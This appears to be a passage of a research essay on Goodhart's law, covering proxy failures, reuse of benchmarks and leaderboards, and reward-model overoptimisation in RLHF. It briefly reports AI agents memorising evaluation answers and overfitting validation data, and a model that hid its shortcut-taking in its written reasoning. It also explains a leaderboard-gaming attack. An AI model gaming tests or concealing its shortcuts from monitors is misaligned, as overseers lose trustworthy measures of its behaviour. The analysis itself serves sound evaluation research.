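A fixed proxy keeps the same relationship to the goal however hard anyone optimises it, but it fails when optimisation reaches cases where it was never accurate. Suppose a music service ranks songs by the share of listeners who finish them. This works well enough for ordinary songs, but almost everyone finishes a ten-second track, even if they don't enjoy it. If the service searches its whole catalogue for the highest share, it will recommend ten-second tracks. Finishing such a short track was always poor evidence of enjoyment, but the service had never relied on it before.

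A responding proxy fails because using it changes how well it tracks the real payoff. Once musicians learn how the service ranks songs, they may cut the slow openings and long endings that make listeners skip. Listeners then finish more songs without enjoying them more, so a high share of finished plays is weaker evidence of enjoyment than it used to be, even for ordinary songs.

One can tell the two apart by rechecking the proxy on the kind of case where it used to work. A fixed proxy will be as accurate there as before, but a responding proxy may not be. The difference also affects what the service can test in advance. It could have discovered the problem with ten-second tracks by asking a few listeners, but it could not have observed the musicians' response, which began only after the ranking came into use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a proxy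 may rise and fall with the goal in one set of data and still be a bad thing to maximise. Designers therefore need to test it under the pressure their own optimisation will put on it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. Regressional and extremal failures need nothing more than selection, so they can affect a fixed proxy.

In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. A very high reading usually comes from both a high goal value and a positive error, so the goal value tends to be lower than the reading. If goal and error are both normally distributed with the same spread, a reading 4 points above average means the expected goal value is only 2 points above average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is mild because the option with the highest reading still has the highest expected goal value.

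In the extremal case, selection favours extreme conditions, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different from the usual one. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage when the damage is worst.

Causal failures come from the optimiser's own intervention. A developer who puts windmills wherever the wind is strongest may slow the wind by building them, even if the original measurements were perfect. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique may raise their marks on two different tests but make the marks on each test a poorer guide to the marks on the other.

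Adversarial failures come from other people pursuing their own goals. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is the general claim that the more heavily decisions rest on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it.

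Causal and adversarial failures make a proxy a responding one. The boundary is a little unclear, because people can game a measure without changing what it measures. A job applicant who learns that the employer counts prizes may mention every prize and leave out everything else. Each prize is as good a sign of talent as before, but the applications have changed because of how the employer uses them.

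The proxy in Goodhart's own example was largely one that responds to being used. Goodhart later explained that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas objected to using statistical relationships observed under one policy to predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Goodhart regards his law as slightly broader, since the authorities may respond too. Once they have announced a target, they want to be seen to meet it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the banks they regulate.

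The oil shock and property boom of 1973–74 would also have disturbed the relationship between money and incomes under any policy. Countries tended to target the measure of money with the most stable record, and the best record among several usually owes something to luck. The part of the failure due to that luck would be regressional. But regression alone should make the chosen measure only about as unreliable as the others. Goodhart's observation that the chosen targets broke down most severely is therefore better evidence of a response to targeting.

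### F and S with a proxy

A responding proxy can make every kind of regret misleading, as the example of F and S shows. Suppose the learner sees only a proxy. When F is rested, its proxy and goal values are both 1, and S always gives 0.4 on both. There are three versions of what happens when the learner repeats F:

- Both fall to 0.5. The listener is tired of the song, and the proxy reflects it.
- Only the proxy falls to 0.5. The service might be counting taps on a "like" button, which listeners seldom press twice for the same song, however much they still enjoy it.
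- Only the goal falls to 0.5. The listener lets the song play out of habit.

The table gives average values per round over a long run.

| What falls when F repeats | Proxy, F every round | Proxy, alternating | Goal, F every round | Goal, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Only the proxy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Only the goal | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If both fall, alternation is right, as before. If only the proxy falls, the learner sees the same payoffs, so a learner with no complete policy regret alternates here too. It earns 0.7 a round, whereas repeating F would have earned 1. The greedy policy repeats F because 0.5 is more than 0.4, so it does better here, but only by accident.

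If repeating F lowers the goal but not the proxy, F's reading stays at 1, and repeating it has zero regret by all three definitions. It still loses 0.2 of the goal per round compared with alternation. Redefining regret won't reveal this loss as long as the formula uses the proxy as the payoff. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a measured case from Google's safety card for its AI model Gemini 4 Argon, in which training made a model mention shortcuts less often in its written reasoning without making it take fewer.

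The payoff record is not enough to determine which version holds. It is the same whether both the proxy and the goal fall or only the proxy does. If only the goal falls, the record is the same as for a song that nobody tires of, which the service should play every time.

So the service has to measure enjoyment another way, such as by asking listeners. Under alternation F is always rested, so the proxy and the goal agree in all three versions, and a survey of listeners on that schedule would make the proxy look perfect. The service needs to play F twice in a row for some listeners and then ask them.

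A small survey could be enough. Suppose the figures for the goal are chances that a listener enjoys the song. If only the proxy falls, everyone still enjoys the repeat, so a single "no" rules that version out. If both fall, seven listeners in a row would all say "yes" only once in 128 surveys. (Real answers are less reliable than this, so a real survey would have to be larger.)

A service that can't ask whether the true payoff falls along with the proxy has to guess. Let p be the probability that only the proxy falls; otherwise both fall. Repeating F has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.5p per round, compared with 0.7 for alternation, so repetition is better when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.4, both policies average 0.7, while a service that found out the answer first would average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. The answer is therefore worth 0.12 per round, or 12 over 100 rounds, which is more than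 most improvements to the schedule could add.

### How hard to push a fixed proxy

With a fixed proxy, selecting the options with the highest readings usually helps at first. Whether it keeps helping depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* for a proxy that equals the goal plus an error unrelated to the goal.

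Suppose the goal value of songs is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors are normally distributed, stricter selection always raises the average goal value of the selected songs. If the errors are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1, the average goal value reaches 0.9 when the service selects the top 10% of songs, and stricter selection doesn't change it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but harmless.

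Their strong version, in which further optimisation does harm, can occur when errors follow a power law. Very large errors are then rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose every error is at least 0.1 and the chance of an error above x is (0.1/x)³. Over the whole catalogue, the correlation between proxy and goal is then 0.96, which looks excellent.

| Songs selected | Average goal value |
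|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 15% | 0.91 |
| Top 7.5% | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 |

At the strictest thresholds, nearly every selected song passed because of a very large error, and bad songs get such errors as often as good ones. The average goal value of the selected songs therefore falls back towards 0.5, the result of picking at random. Among the selected songs, the worse ones tend to have higher readings. With a threshold of 2, for example, a song with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and a worthless song needs an error of at least 2. Under this power law, errors above a given level average 1.5 times that level, so the good songs that pass have an average reading of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the worthless ones 0 + 3 = 3.

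El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for when to stop. Under this rule, one should not select fewer than the top 49% of options when the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, or fewer than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99. These limits are probably too strict. In the example above, the limit would be the top 30%, but the best point is near the top 7.5%. One reason is that the derivation takes the variance of an evenly spread goal to be 1 when it is 1/12. Even so, a high correlation across all options is weak evidence that the proxy tracks the goal among the very top ones.

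*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this reasoning to the training of general-purpose AI, where stronger optimisation could increasingly select models that score well because of error.

The errors may also be related to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this and add a benign outcome, in which the proxy gradually loses its ability to rank the top options but the goal keeps rising. They prove that this happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, even if correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

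They also construct a much worse case, in which the least valuable options have the largest errors. Strict selection then pushes the goal value towards its minimum, not just back to its average. In one version, once the threshold is high, each doubling cuts the average goal value by about three quarters. Making extreme errors rarer steepens the fall, because only almost worthless options can then produce them.

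### Stopping before the goal falls

A proxy can also fail without random error, because it leaves out something that matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a world whose value is its happiness x plus its beauty y, while the proxy counts only happiness. Limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20.

Happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a total of 6. Spare resources allow happiness to rise without reducing beauty until the total reaches 6.58. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty. Maximising happiness, the proxy, raises it to 4.25 but leaves no beauty, so the total falls to 4.25.

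Neth shows that the outcome is sure to be worse than the starting point if some unmeasured good is present at the start and losing it completely would outweigh any possible gain. This condition is plausible but doesn't always hold. For example, a world that starts with 2 of each good has a total of 4, so even the lopsided outcome is a slight improvement. The result also covers only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the decline begins.

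In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in simulated learners. They trained policies on proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids that a learner has to cross, and measured the policies' true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The drop was smaller when the learner gave less weight to later rewards.

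Their explanation is geometric. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a limit on what is possible. The policy then slides along that limit, still raising the proxy but perhaps moving away from the goal. This suggests a stopping rule if there is a known upper bound on the angle between the directions that raise the proxy and the goal fastest. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement, as a fraction of the gain in its fastest direction, falls below the sine of that bound.

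In Neth's example, the angle between "more happiness" and "more happiness plus beauty" is 45°, which has a sine of 0.71. The gain per unit is 1 until the spare resources run out, then drops to 0.55. The rule therefore stops optimisation at a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But if the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 10°, the rule would let optimisation continue until the total had fallen to 5.67, below its starting value.

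In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, stopping early prevented every drop in the true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule guards against the worst goal that the bound allows, which is usually not the real goal.

Designers could use a less capable optimiser instead of stopping a capable one early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result called Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. If they limit the agent's capabilities enough, there is some simple proxy that would lead it to improve on the present situation, but the designers would still have to find that proxy.

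### When going all the way is right

Optimising fully for a proxy is sometimes better than holding back. Suppose a service will play 100 songs to a listener who benefits either only from jazz or only from classical music. The service thinks jazz is 51% likely and will never find out which it is. Playing only jazz has an expected benefit of 51 songs, compared with 50 for an even split. The best plan therefore ignores the classical possibility completely, even though this looks like over-optimising a proxy.

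The argument requires each song to add as much benefit as the one before. If the benefit grew only with the square root of the number of suitable songs, all jazz would be worth 5.1 on average and an even split 7.1. There must also be no good compromise. Jazz arrangements of classical pieces, for example, would be worth 70 if they gave 0.7 of the benefit in either case. Finally, the service must have no chance to learn more, and one of its two guesses must be right, since no mixture of jazz and classical will help a listener who benefits from silence.

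People who fear pushing a proxy too far therefore usually believe that one of these conditions fails. The conditions probably do fail for most things people value, since doubling one good rarely makes up for losing another.

### What changes when the proxy responds

The results on selection and stopping assume that every option has a goal value and a proxy reading before anyone chooses, and that choosing doesn't change either. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the error to depend on the goal, but not on selection. A proxy that responds to selection breaks this assumption. When the service promotes songs that people finish, musicians write different songs, and next year's errors come from a different distribution. A safe threshold or stopping angle estimated from last year's songs may no longer be safe.

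One can restore the assumption by treating each complete policy as a single option whose value includes everyone's response to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do this in a simulation of a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever they have been shown. After five items, what the simulated user has already seen counts for as much as their original taste, but the designer's test assumes that this takes 50 items.

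Across 100,000 sampled versions of the recommender, which differed in how sharply they adjusted to feedback, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best true score of any version was 56,539.

This is suggestive evidence at most, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept. Their scoring formula gives 100,000 for a recommendation that matches the user's taste exactly and only about 100 for one that misses by 0.1, so a small error can ruin the total. The formula also measures closeness to the user's current taste, which the recommender has helped to form, so even the "true" score may not be what the user would have wanted at the outset. (A recommender that plans ahead could shift tastes on purpose.)

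El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that their theorems probably don't cover this kind of feedback, because the error is unlikely to be independent of the goal. In practice, the designer also has to know how people would respond to a complete policy to score it correctly, and records from before the policy came into use can't show that.

### Using a proxy now or keeping it for later

If heavy use makes a proxy less informative, relying on it is an action whose payoff depends on how much it has been used. The learner has to weigh selecting hard on the proxy now against keeping it informative for later. Suppose gentle selection does the proxy no harm, while hard selection gains an extra 0.3 in the current round but makes the proxy worth 0.05 less in the next. Whether hard selection is worthwhile depends on how the damage changes in later rounds.

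Some proxies recover when selection eases. Exam marks might do so if schools drill pupils only in the subjects inspectors are currently watching. If half the damage disappears each round, one hard selection reduces the payoff by 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + ... = 0.1 in total. Selecting hard every time is then right, with a net gain of 0.2 per round. If the damage were more than three times as large, gentle selection would be better, or perhaps alternating hard and gentle selection if the damage did not simply add up.

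Other proxies don't recover but can be replaced, as when an exam board writes new questions because the old ones have leaked. Test sets for AI models are similar. If replacing the proxy subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, the best plan is to select hard four or five times and then replace it. Four hard selections gain 1.2 and lose 0.3 to accumulated damage. Subtracting 0.5 for the replacement leaves 0.4, or 0.1 per round. If the replacement subtracts 1 instead, the net gain almost disappears.

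Replacement also requires someone to find a new proxy that works. Neth discusses a method that changes what the proxy measures at every step and is guaranteed to reach the best outcome under certain assumptions. The objection is that the designers would need to know how much each feature contributes to the goal, and if they knew that, they would have little need for a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things are visibly getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. The designers would then need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling. But if people respond slowly, the goal may not start to fall until long after optimising the proxy has done the damage.

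A proxy may also be lost permanently. Employees who discover that a confidential survey affected their pay may never answer one frankly again. A hard selection then causes a loss of 0.05 in every remaining round, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than six rounds remain. The best plan is to select gently until near the end, much as the best schedule for F and S allows two plays of F in a row only in the last two rounds.

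It is often hard to know in advance which kind of proxy one has. Central banks in the 1970s didn't intend to make their monetary targets useless by relying on them. Gerald Bouey, then governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

This kind of wear is harder to plan around than a tired listener. When F's payoff drops from 1 to 0.5, the learner observes the drop. When a proxy becomes less informative, its readings may stay high or even rise, so the learner can't estimate the damage or the rate of recovery without measuring the goal separately. That separate measurement can wear out too if the service starts choosing songs or paying staff according to survey results, because the survey then becomes another proxy being optimised. To keep the survey useful as a check, the service has to leave at least some of the answers out of its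 decisions.

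## Test sets that are reused

Developers want a predictive model to be accurate on new cases. They can't measure this directly, so they hold back some examples with known answers, called the test set (or holdout), and use the model's score on them as a proxy for its accuracy on new data. The proxy works well at first. If the developers know nothing about the test items, a score on 1,000 of them will usually be within about three percentage points of the model's true accuracy.

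Each score on a reused test set reveals a little about the items in it. Developers who use the scores to decide what to try next may produce models that partly fit the quirks of the test set, and the score can then rise while accuracy on new data stays the same. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists this among the standard objections to benchmarks and connects it with Goodhart's law.

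Testing is adaptive when earlier scores influence what is tested next. A team that chooses 100 models before it sees any scores can test them all and correct for the fact that the best one was probably lucky. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that such corrections stop working if the team uses earlier scores to pick each model. It then has to allow for every model it might have tested. If it reacts to each score in one of two ways, 20 scores can lead to about a million different final models. The problem extends beyond machine learning. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) names adaptivity as one of the main reasons research findings are often false.

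### A vote among coin tosses

A participant who sees only test scores can use them to make guesswork look like a good model. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the participant submits 100 classifiers that answer every item by tossing a coin. Some score a little above 50% and others a little below. Reversing every answer of a classifier that scored 48% gives one that scores 52%, so the participant reverses all those that scored below 50%, then submits the majority vote of the 100 on each item. This final submission has an expected score of about 60%, but its accuracy on new items is still 50%.

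For k classifiers and n items, the calculation goes as follows:

- A coin-tossing classifier's score differs from 50% by 1/√(2πn) on average, or 1.26 points here. After the flips, each classifier is therefore right on any given test item with probability 0.5126.
- Out of 100 votes on an item, 51.26 are right on average, with a standard deviation of about √k/2 = 5.
- That average is 1.26/5 = 0.25 standard deviations above half the votes, so the majority is right with probability 0.60.

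As long as k is well below n, this comes to

expected score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n)

The error grows with the square root of the number of queries and shrinks with the square root of the size of the test set. The expected score would be 69% with 400 classifiers, and 53% with 100 classifiers and 10,000 items.

Picking the best of the 100 classifiers would give a score of about 54%. The best of 10,000 would score about 56%, whereas a vote among 10,000 would get 99% of the test items right. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the general rates. For k models fixed in advance and n test items, the largest error in the test scores grows like √(log k/n), but for adaptively chosen models it can grow like √(k/n). The vote reaches the second rate even though only the last of the 101 submissions depends on earlier scores.

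Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version of this attack in *The Ladder* that discards the classifiers below 50% instead of flipping them. They simulated a contest under the rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The public leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 labels. The attacker's public score kept improving, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle rounds its scores to five decimal places, but even rounding to the nearest 1.6 percentage points would not have stopped the attack.

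### Making the set last longer

A test set lasts longer if each answer reveals less about it. With the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, analysts can use a training set freely but can query the holdout only through an algorithm. For each model, the algorithm compares the score on the training set with the score on the holdout. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

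Suppose the coin-tossing participant faces this algorithm with 1,000 training items, 1,000 holdout items and a threshold of five points. Without the noise, the two scores are within five points of each other for about 97 of the 100 classifiers, so the participant sees only the training scores for these. The vote then fits the training set, scoring about 60% there but only about 50% on the holdout. That difference is above the threshold, so the algorithm reports the holdout score.

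The holdout can answer a number of queries exponential in its size, as long as few of them overfit. But for 1,000 queries, at most ten of which overfit, the published bound requires about 17 million holdout items to keep the answers within ten points of the truth with 95% probability. A much smaller set may well be enough in practice.

A competition's leaderboard only has to show each team's best score. Blum and Hardt's Ladder therefore publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of two points, a team can see at most about 50 new scores, however many models it submits. Even with no margin, only about five of 100 classifiers that guess at random would set a new record on average, so a team would have about five useful classifiers for the vote instead of 100.

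For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), a bound that hardly depends on k. But halving this bound takes about eight times as many test items, compared with four times for models fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness, so that halving the bound takes a little under six times as many items.

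Participants also lose feedback, because a team sees no change if its model improves by less than the margin, and doesn't learn how badly a failed idea did. This may not affect the final ranking much. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system. But a participant with several accounts can weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

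### Evidence from real benchmarks

Most benchmarks have used neither remedy, yet researchers have had trouble finding harm from reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) closely followed the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had reused for years, and scored existing models on them. Accuracy fell on both benchmarks, by 11–14% on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If later models had won by fitting the old images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. A more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the new images were slightly harder.

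In the same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which came from test data used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested a reason. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Feldman and colleagues add that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible answers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, their best attack gained about three points with 5,000 queries. The coin-tossing example also used one query for every ten items, but the gain there was ten points.

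These studies looked at human developers. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude develop models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds. After each round the agent saw a score on a validation set, a test set used during development. Those scores stayed close to the scores on a hidden holdout throughout, even though AI agents can run many more experiments than people, which one might expect to make a test set unreliable sooner.

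Bertran and colleagues then measured how much information about the validation set the agents' strategies contained. One agent summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent that never saw the validation set rebuilt the model from the summary. The rebuilt model matched or beat the original, allowing a 5% margin, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can hold little detail about thousands of individual items, so the strategies were mostly general.

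Other agents in the study learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, and they did as well as agents that saw full scores. This suggests that the Ladder's restrictions hinder developers little. The restrictions also allow a usefully tight guarantee about accuracy. With 5,000 test items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers can lead up to the seventh improvement. A bound that allows for all of them puts the seventh model's score within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

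*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, which enters AI agents in machine-learning competitions. In those experiments, choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to agents using the same validation set to guide their search and to pick the final model. But the figure probably overstates the effect of this reuse, because choosing by test score also favours submissions that were lucky on the test set. For example, the best of 100 classifiers that guess by coin toss can score 54% by luck alone.

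Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of that kind of choice in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the model that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the model chosen on the test set had a test score 0.08 to 0.18 points higher on average, depending on the type of model. On MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs, the difference was 1.0 to 1.6 points. In nearly half the runs on CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same settings.

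Tuning every type of model on the test set left the rankings unchanged on three benchmarks. On the other two, a single neighbouring pair swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report such tuning openly instead of treating it as a disgrace. This is sensible, but the rankings are reliable only if everyone tunes in the same way. On MRPC, the second-best type of model scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, higher than the best type's 86.2% when tuned on validation data.

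The experiment also provides little evidence about adaptivity, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, because random search picks all 30 combinations without using any scores. Methods that learn from earlier scores might overfit more.

### Several ways to be best

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with a single score. Language model benchmarks often report several scores, which users weigh differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can remove the protection the Ladder offers.

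Suppose three models, submitted in turn, have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. If the tasks are weighted equally, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 0.4 against 0.5, and the third sets no record. But for a user who cares only about the second task, the third model is the best so far, with an error of 0.1 against 0.4. A leaderboard that serves every user therefore has to reveal something about all three models. The Ladder works because clear records are rare, but with more criteria they may not be rare. The number of models that can each beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

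Allouah and Duchi ask how many test items a leaderboard needs if it must report the best score so far under any weighting, for k adaptive submissions. At a fixed level of accuracy, they prove that:

- With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows like log k, as it does for models chosen in advance.
- Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows like √k, which is as bad as having to answer every adaptive query accurately.

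Between these two cases, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For k = 1,000,000 submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it can't be used to calculate exactly how many criteria are too many for a real benchmark.

The proof uses a series of models, each guaranteed to be the best so far under its own weighting. The developer shifts each model's scores slightly, by an amount that depends on a fact about the test data. Because the new model is the best, the leaderboard has to report its score, which reveals that fact. The developer can repeat this in every round. A similar argument works even if the leaderboard only names the winner. Restricting the weightings helps a great deal. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the √k penalty appears only when there are about as many criteria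 as submissions.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using stored results. Each submission was a router, which used a random rule to send each question to one of two language models. The attacker made 32,768 submissions (2,048 for LiveBench) and then combined the promising routers by majority vote. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a record. With multi-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

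The score gap in the table is the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on held-out items at any point during an attack. The figures are 90th percentiles over 250 trials, in percentage points. A false winner ranks first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Score gap, single score | Score gap, multi-task | False winners, single score | False winners, multi-task |
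|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 4.1 | 8.4 | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out items, so all its first places were false. Single-score feedback also failed in almost half the trials, probably because any improvement on the best score counted, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point, false winners on HELM Capabilities fell to 8.4% with single-score feedback but only to 66.8% with multi-task feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but they can also hide real improvements.

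Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work causes this kind of damage. Still, the fact that ImageNet and Kaggle have held up well under reuse is weak evidence about benchmarks with many criteria, because record scores were rare in that setting.

### Leaked answers, and why rest does not help

Adaptive overfitting can happen even if no test question or answer leaks. Leaks are a separate problem that limiting feedback doesn't solve, because a model trained on the answers can do well on its first submission. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates this with small models built to cheat on public test sets. One scored 99.9% on LegalBench, where the best model on the public leaderboard had 75.7%. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two coding agents improved its score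 by memorising between 19 and 41 evaluation answers per run.

Bertran and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of overfitting by giving their agents the validation items and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had often trained on the validation items, so this is evidence about the effect of leaked validation data, not of repeated queries.

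Neither kind of damage shows in the score itself, so only fresh items can reveal that the coin-tossing participant's accuracy is still 50%.

A worn test set has to be replaced, because leaving it unused doesn't restore it. After a year without queries, the same vote would still score 60% on the same 1,000 items. The items still work as well as ever for a developer whose work wasn't influenced by earlier scores. But most developers start from published models and settings that those scores helped to select, and waiting doesn't remove that influence.

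## Reward models retrained on the policy's own output

Companies that train chatbots keep rebuilding the proxy they optimise against, whereas a test set keeps the same items however often developers use it. The proxy is a second model, called a reward model, which learns to predict people's judgements of the chatbot's answers. It scores the answers during training because people can't judge them all.

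Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model that already imitates good answers. This model is the policy, because it is the rule that picks an answer to each prompt. Training then has three steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers fit the reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%.
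3. The policy learns to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

The penalty grows with the logarithm of how much likelier the policy is to write an answer than the original model was. If the penalty's strength is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3 points. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the process from the first step with the new policy.

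### A reward model that stays fixed

The penalty is needed because the reward model has been trained only on the original model's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy's answers move away from those. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised against the small models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the highest-scoring one.

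The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the policy's average drift, measured by the same logarithm as the penalty. The gold score then follows

best-of-n: d(α − βd)  and  reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula has the same shape as the caviar eater's average payoff. It peaks at half the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at about 37% of that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

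Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A stronger drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings. A purely regressional failure with normally distributed errors would never make answers worse, so it can't explain the fall in the gold score.

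Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes. So the decline can happen without a separate reward model.

### How retraining makes the score respond

A fixed reward model keeps overrating the same answers however often the policy produces them. Retraining should correct this, because people now compare the current policy's answers, including those that exploit the reward model's mistakes. But retraining also makes the score a responding proxy, one that changes with the policy's output. The policy's answers determine which mistakes people get a chance to correct, and each correction also shifts the scores of other answers, because the same parameters produce all the scores.

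Retraining can go wrong even if every label is accurate. Suppose a policy can change only the length of its answers, and an answer of y paragraphs has a true value of 4y − y², so two paragraphs are best. The reward model can't fit this curve because it can only give the same number of points, w, for every paragraph. After each small change in the policy, the developers label its new answers correctly and retrain the reward model on them. This sets w to 4 − y, so the current answers get exactly the right score.

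| Paragraphs now | True value now | Points per paragraph | Predicted value with one more | True value with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

When answers are two paragraphs long, the reward model predicts that a third paragraph would add two points, but it would actually subtract one. The policy therefore keeps lengthening its answers until they reach four paragraphs and are worth nothing. Four paragraphs is a stable point at twice the best length, just as the greedy eater has twice the best share of caviar.

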